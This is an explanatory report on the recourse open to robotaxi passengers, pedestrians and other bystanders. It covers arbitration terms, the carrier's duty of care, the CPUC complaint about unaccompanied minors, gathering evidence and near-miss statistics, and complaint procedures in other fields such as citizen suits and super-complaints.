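A passenger hurt in a robotaxi has some advantages over an injured pedestrian. The operator knows her name and route, she can reach its staff by pressing a button, and she can tell the car to pull over. But she agreed to the operator's terms when she opened her account, and those terms usually waive her right to a jury.

### Controls during the ride

Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* describes two buttons on the car's touchscreen and in the app. "Pull Over" stops the car at the nearest safe location and connects the passenger to a representative, while "Support" connects her without stopping the car. If the car detects a collision, it should stop in its lane, turn on its hazard lights and open a voice link to staff, who call 911 if nobody answers. Tesla also has a collision claim form that people outside the car can use too.

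Waymo's cars have a help button and a pullover button. The *Waymo One Terms of Service* (Waymo, 2023) allow a passenger to press the pullover button only if she needs to get out before her destination. This rule discourages pranks, and a passenger frightened by the car's driving can still use the button if she decides to get out. She may not touch the steering wheel or the brake pedal.

These controls work only if the car can find somewhere to stop. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross intersections with dead traffic lights. The staff received more requests than they could handle, so cars waited in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections. This account comes from comments to the CPUC by a rival, Tesla (2026), but it cites Waymo's own filing. Tesla added that its ride-hailing cars in the area completed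 every trip that day, but those cars had human drivers.

A pullover button is of little use in a car that is waiting for permission to move. The passenger can stay inside or step out into a dark intersection. Tesla tells riders to stay inside after an unexpected stop unless staff say otherwise, which is sensible on a freeway but could be dangerous on a trolley track.

Failures also happen without power cuts. In a video that spread widely in January 2025, a passenger named Mike Johns filmed his Waymo circling a car park in Arizona while he asked a support agent on the phone to stop it. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car rightly would not drive at them, but this left her stuck until they moved.

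### What riders agree to

Most robotaxi terms send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case and courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds. The table compares Waymo's terms with two others. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service* covers rides with a safety driver, not Tesla's driverless service. Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides* covers Uber customers riding in cars supplied by Motional, a developer controlled by Hyundai. The waiver relies on the arbitration clause in Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use*.

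| | Waymo | Tesla | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the arbitration? | JAMS, a private arbitration company | The American Arbitration Association | Whoever Uber's terms specify |
| How can a rider opt out? | By email within 30 days of first accepting the terms | By letter within 30 days of accepting | The waiver itself offers no way |
| Can riders bring a class action? | No | No | No |
| What is the limit on damages? | The fare | The fare or $100, whichever is more | The fare |
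| Does the limit apply to injuries? | Not if Waymo's negligence or a defect caused them | The terms make no exception | Not if a design defect or gross negligence caused them |

Waymo's terms in the table date from October 2023, but the arbitration clause was still there in March 2026, when the injury lawyer Ryan Cowan opened an account. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, Cowan (2026) advises other lawyers that the clause is enforceable against account holders.

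The damages limit matters most to people who lose money without being hurt. Suppose a passenger pays $25 for a ride to the airport, the car stalls, and she misses a $400 flight. Waymo's terms exclude the cost of the flight and a replacement taxi, so she can recover $25 at most. A class action might make hundreds of such claims worth a lawyer's time, but she has also waived her right to join one. She can still go to small claims court, but the limit applies there too.

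Motional's exception for injuries is narrower than Waymo's because it leaves out ordinary negligence. A passenger hurt because a technician forgot to check the brakes might be able to recover no more than one fare. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits for injuries, and the California Supreme Court has struck down waivers of negligence in services the public depends on since *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963). A passenger who assumes the limit applies may give up a good claim.

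Tesla's arbitration clause is the broadest. It covers disputes about "any aspect of the relationship" between the rider and Tesla, including earlier claims about what the company said of its products. Someone who believes Tesla misled her about her own car could therefore have to arbitrate that dispute because she took a single ride.

Waymo also forbids people to ride to gather information for litigation or enforcement without its written permission. A passenger who films a frightening moment on her way to work probably isn't breaking this rule, since she didn't take the ride for that reason. But a safety campaigner who books ten rides past a school to see how the cars behave would break the contract, and Waymo could close her account.

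A Waymo rider can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of signing up by sending an email with her full name and a clear statement that she is opting out. After that, she can't opt out even if she is injured, and an update to the terms reopens the choice only if it materially changes the arbitration clause. Few people think about lawsuits in their first month of using an app, so it makes sense to send the email on the day they sign up.

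### Whether arbitration is a fair exchange

Businesses generally defend arbitration as faster and cheaper than court, which is a reasonable argument for small claims. Waymo caps the rider's filing fee at $250 and pays the arbitrator, and the hearing takes place in the county of her billing address. A passenger with a $15,000 injury might do better in arbitration than in a court case that needs $40,000 of expert work, although she would still have to pay any experts she used.

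Giving up court for arbitration is worse for a passenger with a serious injury. Waymo's terms specify JAMS's streamlined rules, which JAMS designed for claims of up to $250,000 and which allow less discovery than a court. The terms provide for "reasonable discovery", but an arbitrator decides what that means. They also make the arbitration confidential. The Center for Justice & Democracy, a US group that campaigns for access to the courts, objects that a rider who can't sue may be unable to expose a problem that endangers everyone else. Confidential settlements have the same effect, but families choose whether to accept them.

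Arbitrators can make large awards. One awarded $40 million against Uber over Emily Normandin-Parker's death, after her parents sued in court and the parties then agreed to arbitrate. The award came nearly three years after her death, and her father told CalMatters that Uber had tried to stop the family from talking about it. An arbitrator's reasoning also binds nobody else, so the next family has to argue the same points again.

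Riders who challenge the arbitration clause in court face a recent precedent against them. Gino Wilkins, a Cruise employee, was injured in one of the company's cars while riding off duty as a customer, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026). The trial court refused to send his suit to arbitration because Cruise hadn't shown that he had agreed to it, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2026. Mondaq's *Employee Was Bound By Customer Arbitration Agreement For Off-Duty Ride* explains that the sign-up screen was uncluttered, showed the links to the terms in orange, and stated that continuing meant agreeing to them. The terms bound Wilkins whether or not he had read them.

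### Guests and pedestrians

A pedestrian without an account has made no contract with the operator, so she can sue in court. It is less clear whether a pedestrian who has a Waymo account from an earlier ride can do the same. The arbitration clause covers disputes relating to Waymo's "Services", which the terms define to include its cars, so read literally it could cover a claim by a pedestrian hit by one. In 2024 Disney argued that a lawsuit over a woman's death after a restaurant meal should go to arbitration, partly because her husband had once signed up for its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it.

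Guests riding on someone else's account are the hardest case. Waymo says its terms bind them and makes the account holder responsible for getting their agreement, while Tesla treats anyone who rides as having agreed. A guest who never clicked to accept the terms can argue that she never saw them. Cowan thinks the outcome will depend on facts such as whether she knew of the terms, had a chance to read them, or had ridden as a guest many times. A child has another argument, because California lets minors cancel most of their contracts.

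Companies have won some of these disputes. In a case before the Ventura County Superior Court, Uber cited a series of trial court rulings, some as recent as 2025, that bound people to its terms when someone else had accepted them. Those rulings don't bind other courts. Until an appeal court settles the question, two friends injured in the same back seat could have their claims decided differently, one by an arbitrator and the other by a jury.

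### A stricter duty of care

Under section 2100 of California's Civil Code, anyone who carries people for payment must use "the utmost care and diligence" to carry them safely. A passenger can therefore win by proving a slight lapse, while a pedestrian suing for negligence has to show that the company fell short of ordinary care. If a robotaxi injures both of them, the passenger has less to prove but probably has to make the case to an arbitrator.

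New York's highest court abandoned the stricter duty in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998), so passengers there are owed ordinary reasonable care.

Uber argued in the Normandin-Parker case that it was not a common carrier, the legal term for a business that offers transport to the public. CalMatters reports that the arbitrator rejected this. A robotaxi operator would have a harder time making the argument, because it sells the ride and runs the car itself. No appeal court appears to have decided whether robotaxi operators are common carriers.

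The duty matters especially where cars let people out. Normandin-Parker was drunk when her driver stopped beside the freeway. A robotaxi that pulls over at a passenger's request also has to choose where to stop, and it may be worse than a human driver at noticing that the passenger can barely stand. Under the stricter duty, an operator that knows it carries many drunk people home at night would struggle to argue that it never considered this risk.

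### Disability access

A disabled passenger can have a claim even if there was no crash, because the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids transport companies to discriminate against her. Tesla's *Robotaxi Service Animal Policy* looks vulnerable to such a claim. It allows only "small" service animals, but many guide dogs are Labradors, and federal transport rules require companies to accept service animals with no exception for size. Motional's waiver requires each rider to declare that she is "in good health", which could deter people with chronic illnesses who are able to ride in a car.

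A private ADA suit of this kind can win a court order to change the policy, plus legal fees, but no damages. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act adds at least $4,000 in damages for each violation, which makes a single refused ride worth suing over. The arbitration clause may still apply.

Wheelchair access is harder to win. In 2021 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Lyft because the disabled people suing it had not proved that the changes they wanted to its service were reasonable. But Lyft's drivers bring their own cars, while a robotaxi operator chooses every vehicle in its fleet, so the same request to a robotaxi operator might look more reasonable.

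### The complaint about children riding alone

Passengers can complain to the CPUC. An informal complaint is a message to its staff, who can take it up with the company but don't have to rule on it. A formal complaint starts a process much closer to a trial, as a case against Waymo illustrates.

Four bodies of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents some Uber and Lyft drivers, accuse Waymo of carrying unaccompanied minors. SEIU 1021's *California Gig Workers Union files complaint against Waymo* gives the filing date as 17 March 2026, but the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) stamped the complaint 27 March. The unions want financial penalties, extra requirements for Waymo's driverless service, and the suspension of its permit. They also accuse Waymo of breaking its own passenger safety plan, as the CPUC (2026) noted in a May ruling.

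The rule they rely on, from the commission's 2020 decision on robotaxis, requires operators to ensure that their service is "available only to be chartered by adults 18 years and older". According to CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), Waymo admits that unaccompanied minors have used its cars but argues that the rule covers only who orders the ride. On that reading, a mother may book a Waymo to take her 15-year-old to football practice.

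The wording favours Waymo, since chartering a car is different from riding in it. But a rule that lets any parent send a child alone would do little to protect children. Local News Matters' *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026) also quotes a much plainer sentence in its account of the 2020 rules: "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied". Waymo requires riders to be 18 to travel alone, except for teenagers with special accounts in the Phoenix area.

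SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) includes the plans that Uber and Lyft gave the commission in 2016 for keeping unaccompanied minors out of their cars. Both relied heavily on drivers, who could ask a young-looking passenger's age and cancel the trip, but a robotaxi has no driver to do this. The plans also help Waymo a little, because Uber pointed out that limousines were known to carry unaccompanied teenagers, particularly in prom season, and that the commission had never made limousine companies check for them. Waymo argues that the unions can't complain on behalf of drivers who have carried minors illegally.

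Unlike someone sending an informal complaint, the unions can demand documents and written testimony from Waymo, but the process has been slow. They asked the judge on 1 July to make Waymo answer their requests, and Waymo moved to dismiss the case on 13 July. On 3 August, the judge was still asking whether the two sides had first tried to settle the matter between themselves, as the rules require, and noted that Waymo's response had not dealt with the substance of the request (Goldberg, 2026, *Email Ruling Directing Parties to Provide Additional Information*).

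The unions must prove that Waymo harmed identifiable members, either by taking drivers' business or by endangering members or their children. A parent whose child had ridden alone would find that easier to prove, but she might have booked the ride herself.

The commission can order a company to refund excessive charges to customers, and any fine goes to the state. It can't write new rules in a complaint case, so the extra requirements the unions want may have to wait for the separate rulemaking on robotaxis, where the commission is considering what safeguards a car should have before it carries a child alone. The commission's staff approved Waymo's latest expansion while the request to suspend its permit was pending.

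The timetable set in August allowed for a hearing on 19 November, with final briefs due on 23 December. The judge would then have 60 days, until 21 February 2027, to decide. State law requires the commission to resolve such cases within 12 months, but informal complaints have no such deadline. If the rulemaking ends up allowing teenagers to ride alone, the unions could still win a fine for past trips, but such rides would be legal from then on.

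## Identifying, recording and stopping a system from outside

Unlike a passenger, who can look up her ride in the app, a pedestrian nearly hit by a robotaxi has to work out which car it was, keep evidence of what it did and, if the danger isn't over, find a way to stop it.

### Which car, and whose drone

Robotaxis usually carry the operator's name, but the cars in a fleet look alike, so a witness needs the number plate to identify a particular one. Someone who missed the plate can give the junction, the direction of travel and the time to the minute, and the operator can find the car in its logs. A regulator can't find it this way without asking the operator. Even the operator may be unsure which car is meant if two of its cars were there, as when Jenifer Hanki allegedly hit one Waymo's door and then a second Waymo.

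Texas's complaint portal lets the public look up companies, but US privacy law generally stops states from giving the public the name and address of a car's individual owner. This restriction barely matters for a marked robotaxi but matters more for a privately owned car that drives itself part of the time, especially since a bystander can't see whether a person or the software was driving. Mercedes-Benz got permission from California and Nevada to fit turquoise lamps that light up while its system drives, but such lamps are optional.

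Drones are easier to identify. The FAA requires most of them, including those that companies fly for business, to broadcast a Remote ID signal. The law firm Rupprecht Law says a drone with a built-in transmitter sends a serial number, its position, altitude and speed, the position of its control station, whether there is an emergency, and the time. An older drone with an add-on module sends its take-off point instead of the control station's position, according to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*. The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so most phones within range can pick it up with a suitable app.

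The FAA compares the serial number to a licence plate that everyone can see but only certain officials can look up. A police officer who enters it in the agency's DiSCVR tool gets the registered owner's name, phone number and address (Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR*). The neighbour gets none of these, but the signal alone gives her a dated log of every flight over her garden, and the tracks will usually point to the launch site. The control station's location may be less help, since a delivery company can supervise its drones from a distant office. At present each drone sends the same number on every flight, so she can also count how often each one comes. The FAA may later let operators use a temporary session number instead, which would make that harder.

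*Drones* (2024), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that the local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. The FAA has since built DiSCVR and demonstrated the lookup to officers in March 2026, though most forces still have to request the data through an intermediary. The FAA has told the GAO that its coming rule on drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight will set out how to provide live, networked data on drone locations. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which has been under regulatory review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

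A website owner who wants to identify a software agent can check her server's record of the network address behind each request and the name the program declares, but anyone can fake that name. Some AI companies sign their agents' requests cryptographically so that a site can verify who sent them, but no general rule requires it.

### What a bystander's video can prove

A phone video can show where the car was, what colour the light was, who was in the crosswalk and whether the car stopped, but not what the sensors detected, whether a remote worker was involved or why the car moved. It also tends to start too late, because people reach for their phones after something has frightened them.

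Video can show roughly how fast a vehicle was moving. Suppose a clip runs at 30 frames a second and a car takes 36 frames to travel the 12 metres between two lamp posts. That takes 1.2 seconds, so the car is moving at 10 metres a second, or 22 mph. If the viewer misjudged each end by up to one frame, the true speed was between 9.5 and 10.6 metres a second. That is accurate enough to refute a claim that the car was moving very slowly. But phones often vary their frame rate, so an expert would check the time stamps in the file.

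The same counting can measure some near misses. Traffic engineers use post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a car reaches a spot 0.8 seconds after a pedestrian leaves it, two people timing this from the same video should get nearly the same answer. This partly addresses NHTSA's concern about subjective judgements. Post-encroachment time can't be measured when the car stops short, as it did in Noe Valley, so observers would have to use distance and braking instead.

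A fixed camera is better than a phone because it is already running and also records the cars that pass safely. Austin's school-bus cameras worked for this reason. Home security cameras often overwrite their footage within days or weeks, so a witness should ask the neighbours quickly. She should also keep the original file, since messaging apps tend to compress video and remove the date and location. Now that convincing fake video is easy to make, an untouched original and a second witness matter more.

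### What the car records, and who can see it

NHTSA notes that automated cars usually have several sensors and cameras and advanced recording equipment, so companies can generally report a crash in detail. The operator holds all of this data. Most new American cars also have a simpler device, the event data recorder, but it is little help to a pedestrian who has been hit. It saves a few seconds of speed and braking data when the car's speed changes abruptly, and hitting a person may not slow a two-tonne car enough to trigger it. Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the recorder's data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee. This protects private motorists' privacy, but it also gives a robotaxi operator control over the evidence.

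California's three-year retention rule doesn't cover near misses, but Germany's Road Traffic Act does. Section 1g requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data from both accidents and near misses, such as the vehicle's position, speed, software status and any commands sent from outside. The federal vehicle authority can demand this data and may share the non-personal parts with universities for research.

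Someone filmed by a car in the EU can also ask for the footage, because the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. She would have to supply the time, the place and a description or photograph of herself. The operator might reply that it has already deleted the recording, or that it can't tell which figure is her. If the request succeeds, she would get images of herself, which are useful for proving how close the car came but won't show what the software did.

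Some commenters on NHTSA's crash-reporting order asked for "cryptographic audit ledgers" as well as access. These are records that a company can't alter without detection. A company could build one with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Each day it would hash its log together with the previous day's hash and send the result to a regulator. If somebody later changed an entry, the hashes for that day and every later day would no longer match the regulator's copies. The regulator wouldn't need to see the log, which would address most objections about trade secrets.

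NHTSA declined, saying that design requirements like this fall outside an incident-reporting scheme. That is a fair point about that order, but it leaves the proposal without a suitable scheme. The benefit would also vary from case to case. In the Key Largo crash, where an expert recovered data that Tesla had said it didn't have, a lodged fingerprint might have shown that the data existed. It would not have helped in the Cruise case, where the recording was intact but staff failed to mention the part that mattered. To catch omissions like that, the regulator needs the full recording by default. A log is also only as complete as the software that writes it, so if a car never registered a cyclist, its log will be authentic but will not show the cyclist.

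### Near misses per pass

Suppose residents film two crossings for a few months. The numbers are invented.

| | Crossing A | Crossing B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Near misses | 5 | 2 |
| Robotaxi passes | 3,000 | 300 |
| Near misses per pass | 0.17% | 0.67% |
| 95% interval | 0.05% to 0.39% | 0.08% to 2.4% |

By the count alone, crossing A looks more than twice as bad. But robotaxis drove through it ten times as often, and per pass the rate at crossing B is four times as high. A council with money to improve one crossing would choose differently depending on which row it read. (It might reasonably still choose A, where more people had a fright.)

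The last row shows how uncertain the two rates are. For crossing A, the bottom of the interval is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of five or more near misses, and the top is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of five or fewer. The two intervals overlap widely. If both crossings were equally dangerous per pass, at least two of the seven near misses would still happen at B about 13% of the time. So the residents have good reason to keep filming B but can't yet say it is worse. If the same rates held over ten times as many passes, the intervals would shrink to 0.12–0.22% for A and 0.41–1.03% for B, and the difference would be hard to dispute.

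This assumes that each pass carries the same risk, which a software update or a week of roadworks could change. The residents should also define a near miss before they start counting, or they'll be tempted to count more at the crossing they already dislike.

Suppose they had filmed 300 passes at B and seen no near misses. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no near miss in *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 passes, the rate could still be as high as 1%, six times the rate they measured at A. To show with 95% confidence that the rate at B is no higher than 0.17%, they would need about 1,800 passes without a near miss.

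The rule also applies to results that favor the operators. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study of robotaxi crashes, found that Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.06 per million miles. Human drivers on comparable roads had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million. Waymo's record was encouraging, but it was compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human one. Ruling out a rate above the human one would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

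Operators do not normally publish how often their cars use a particular crossing, so the residents have to estimate it by watching the footage from, say, ten randomly chosen hours a week and scaling up. The same footage would show how many human drivers passed and how many had near misses, which is the comparison an operator will ask for first.

### What outside analysts have managed

Federal crash reports need a lot of cleaning before analysts can use them. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation off, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. This left 736 incidents. From the narratives, they judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of these to the police, and 64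 of the 159 involved a Waymo with no human driver. They could calculate a crash rate only from those 64, because no other company published the mileage they needed.

Some of the results are uncertain because they come from very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes involving a cyclist was 19% above the human rate, but that figure was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below to 269% above. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. With one fewer crash, it would have been about 48% below the human rate. An outsider who quotes either figure as proof of danger makes the same mistake as a company that quotes a short clean record as proof of safety.

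The researchers said their method of reading narratives is unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, and they want NHTSA to ban the complete redaction of narratives. Tesla withheld all 17 of its narratives until it released them in 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that the narratives showed most of the crashes weren't the software's fault, so withholding them probably harmed Tesla more than publishing them would have.

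Crash narratives can be very informative when companies leave them in. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious driverless crashes over seven months. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or light. Waymo's own mistakes mostly came from excessive caution. In October 2025, one of its cars strayed onto a freeway it wasn't cleared for and stopped in the right lane. After more than two minutes, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A spreadsheet that recorded only that the Waymo was stationary would have made it look blameless.

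The California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Dashboard, which Matthew Raifman's team at Berkeley built from government data, lets people who can't clean a database examine some of that data. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, while its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The rise mostly reflects a growing fleet. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, which would have lowered the crash rate even if the cars had driven no better.

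The dashboard also has the same gaps as the federal reports, so a resident can't learn much from it about her own crossing or find a rate for companies that don't publish their mileage. Raifman thinks automated cars are probably safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

Comparing two official sources can expose gaps in either. In October 2023, Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog reported that 31 Cruise crashes from that July and August were in NHTSA's database but not in the California DMV's. Differences in reporting rules may explain some of these, but an outsider comparing the databases could at least see that there was something to ask about.

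AV Watch, another Berkeley project, collects witnesses' reports of near misses and passes them to the DMV. It says a report takes under 30 seconds and is anonymous by default. These reports could reveal a dangerous crossing that doesn't appear in any crash database, but they have no denominator, so they can't show how high the rate of near misses is. The DMV also can't contact an anonymous witness for more information.

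### A stop control for bystanders

Passengers have a pullover button, and Californian officials have a voice link and an emergency line. A pedestrian who sees a robotaxi about to drive into wet concrete has none of these. Anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, because the cars are designed not to hit people. In July 2023 activists in San Francisco found that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet also worked. But these methods are dangerous, leave no record of who stopped the car or why, and can be used by harassers as easily as by rescuers.

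A proper control would need at least three things, the first of which is authentication. The car should respond only to someone physically beside it, which a short-range signal or a button on the bodywork could ensure. A stop command that worked over the internet would be a serious security risk, since anyone who stole the key could stop a whole fleet. Asking for the person's identity as well would deter pranks, but requiring an app and an account would shut out children, tourists and people without a phone.

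A stop button would also need a record of the time, the place, the reason given and what the operator's staff did next, and the person who pressed it would need a receipt. Otherwise, the operator would again hold the only account of what happened.

The hardest requirement is protection against false stops. If somebody pressed the button for no good reason once every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have 400 false stops a week. At two minutes each, they would block lanes for a total of about 13 hours a week across all its cities. Even if that total were tolerable, the stops would cluster outside bars and near protests, and some would trap a passenger with the person she was trying to get away from. A time limit, a cap on repeated presses and a remote worker checking the cameras would all help, but none of them would make it safe to stop on a trolley track.

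Stopping a moving car in the wrong place can cause a crash, as the freeway incident showed. The case is much stronger for a "hold" control that only keeps a stationary car still than for a button that stops a moving one. A hold control could protect a mechanic under the car, a child who has fallen in front of it, or a hose that firefighters have laid across the road. It might not have helped the woman in San Francisco, because the Cruise car moved off too soon after the impact for anybody to find a button. That car needed to stay still on its own until a person had checked underneath.

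A cheaper step would be to open the officials' voice link to everyone. The equipment already exists in California, so the main cost there would be more staff. A call wouldn't stop the car by itself, but it would put a human in charge of the decision and create a record. Operators could fairly object that nuisance calls might delay a firefighter's, but that is a reason to give officials priority rather than exclude the public.

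A stop control makes less sense for drones, since a drone that stops flying falls. US law also treats shooting one down as an attack on an aircraft and prohibits jamming its signals. Website owners have more options against an agent, since they can block its network address, close its account or cancel its access key. However, this protects only their own sites, and the agent may return from another address.

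### Designing a system to be contested

Most of these measures help outsiders challenge systems that were designed without them in mind. Kars Alfrink, a design researcher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, argues that developers should build in ways to dispute a system from the start. *Contestable AI by Design*, the framework he and his colleagues published in 2022, combines five features of a system with six practices for developing it. The features are built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The practices include safeguards before launch, and quality checks and third-party oversight afterwards. Under the framework, developers should use disputes to improve the system for everyone as well as to settle individual grievances.

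*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to Amsterdam's camera cars. People drive these cars, and software reads the plates of parked vehicles to find any whose owners haven't paid for parking. The study presents a two-minute video about an imagined version that looks for rubbish on the streets. In the video, residents feel spied on, see their belongings mistaken for rubbish, or find that out-of-date software has left real rubbish uncollected. They get an explanation, contact the city, argue their case with an official and reach a decision. The city then changes the system, for example by having a person check the images before anyone acts on them.

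The researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed them about what would get in the way. They grouped the answers into three obstacles.

- **Taking part.** Residents need knowledge, time and some trust in the city before they can dispute anything. Wealthier neighbourhoods already report more stray rubbish and get better service, so a system that responds to each complaint could widen the gap.
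- **Democratic control.** Many disputes are really about policy, which elected politicians decide, yet the politicians often don't understand the software and the developers don't answer to voters.
- **Capacity.** The city lacks staff, money and a clear path from a complaint to the people who can change the code. One interviewee said that the officials who handle freedom of information requests were two years behind.

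The study's rubbish-spotting system never existed, and the researchers interviewed officials but no residents, so nobody has shown that the design would lead to better or fairer decisions.

These obstacles apply fairly well to robotaxis. Most reports to AV Watch or a 311 line will come from people with the time and confidence to complain, so a map of the reports would partly reflect who complains. It would be a mistake to use that map to move cars from streets with many complaints to streets with few. The Amsterdam officials' point about policy also applies to a city like San Diego, whose objections were largely about rules that a software team couldn't change.

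The comparison is weaker when it comes to the relationship between the parties. Amsterdam runs its camera cars, or hires the company that does, and must answer to the people it fines. A robotaxi operator is a private company that has no contract with the pedestrian and often none with the city. A driver fined for parking also gets a letter, a case number and six weeks to object. A pedestrian who has jumped out of a robotaxi's way gets no such letter, and the "decision" she wants to dispute was over in a second.

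Amsterdam already lets people who get a parking fine see the photographs of their car online, with bystanders and other plates blurred, before they decide whether to appeal. A robotaxi operator could adopt this almost unchanged, showing its footage to someone who enters a time, a place and a plate. Fisher could then have watched the seconds before his daughter fell and judged for himself when the car stopped. The operator would need to check that the person asking was there, so that people couldn't use the site to track strangers, and would need to keep near-miss footage for longer than it might like.

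## Procedures from other fields that oblige an authority to answer

The California DMV can demand a car's records after a near miss, but it owes no decision to the pedestrian who reported it. Lawmakers in other fields have faced the same problem, where an outsider sees a violation and the authority is too busy or unwilling to act. Some laws let the outsider go to court in the authority's place, and others set a deadline for the authority to answer.

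### Citizen suits against polluters

Under the US Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act, members of the public can sue a polluter. They must first send a notice to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), saying which limit the company broke, where and when, and then wait 60 days. They can sue if the company is still in violation and the government hasn't taken it to court. The judge can order the company to comply, impose penalties that go to the US Treasury, and make the company pay the other side's lawyers.

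The EPA never has to reply to the notice. But if it stays silent, a judge has to decide the case, so the agency can't end the matter by ignoring it.

These suits depend heavily on public data. Many polluters must measure and report what they release, and anyone can compare the reports with the permit. Two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over air pollution from its complex in Baytown, Texas, relying largely on the company's own reports. They won a penalty of $14.25 million, which a federal appeals court left in place in December 2024.

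A single past violation is usually not enough to bring a citizen suit under the Clean Water Act. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege in good faith that violations are continuing or likely to recur. Plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, but they don't need to have fallen ill. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Court accepted that people had standing because they had reasonably stopped swimming and fishing in a river due to the pollution.

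California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on toxic chemicals, uses the same 60-day notice and gives the person who sues a quarter of the penalty. Private enforcers now send thousands of notices a year. A few law firms account for many of them, and most of the settlement money goes to lawyers' fees. Critics say many of these cases produce little except more warning labels.

### Super-complaints in Britain

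In Britain, only consumer bodies designated by the government can file a super-complaint, which alleges that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. Under section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002, *Super-complaints to OFT*, the Competition and Markets Authority must publish a response within 90 days and say whether it will act.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a similar duty to respond. The consumer group Which? filed a super-complaint about home and travel insurance on 23 September 2025, and the FCA responded on 18 December, 86 days later (HFW's *FCA response to Which? super-complaint*). In its 38-page response, the FCA denied that it had intervened too little but accepted that the market had clear weaknesses (Insurance Post's *FCA partly rebuffs Which? but widens insurance crackdown*). Which? got two targeted investigations, according to its own researcher (Sobers,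 in *FCA responds to Which? insurance super-complaint*).

The super-complaint with the largest consequences was the one Citizens Advice made in 2005 about payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many people who couldn't use it. Banks eventually repaid more than £38 billion, although much of that followed later action by the courts and the financial regulator.

The competition regulator receives at most about one super-complaint a year, so it has no backlog, but qualifying to file one is difficult. Since 31 December 2025, organisations have also been able to file super-complaints about online services with Ofcom, the communications regulator. *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) requires them to show that they represent users or the public, can act independently of the companies, and regularly contribute to public debate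 as experts, but they don't need to be on a government list.

Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether an organisation qualifies, then 90 days to publish its response and reasons. Time spent waiting for information Ofcom has requested does not count. An organisation can normally file only once every six months, and Ofcom may reject a complaint that repeats one it answered in the past two years. If the complaint concerns a single service, the organisation must show that the issue is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people.

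Which? (2025) told Ofcom that its draft guidance was too restrictive and would make it "very challenging" for organisations with robust evidence to complain. Ofcom announced the final version in February in its *Statement and Guidance* (2026).

### Data-protection complaints in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data protection authorities to answer complaints from individuals. Under Article 77, a person who believes an organisation has mishandled her data can complain, free of charge, to the authority where she lives, works or believes the violation happened. The authority must investigate as far as appropriate and tell her the outcome. Under Article 78, she can take the authority to court if it rejects her complaint, or if three months pass without news of its progress or outcome.

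The authority only has to update the complainant within three months, so one that writes in the twelfth week to say it is still investigating has probably complied. The European Commission reported in 2024 that authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year and that the median time to close one ranges from one to 12 months, depending on the country.

Cross-border complaints can take much longer, because the authority where the company has its main EU base takes the lead. In January 2019 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Spotify had not given a user all the data it held about him. Noyb later took the Swedish authority to court for failing to decide, and in June 2023 the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor (about €5 million). A new EU regulation, which applies from 2027, generally gives the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision in cross-border cases.

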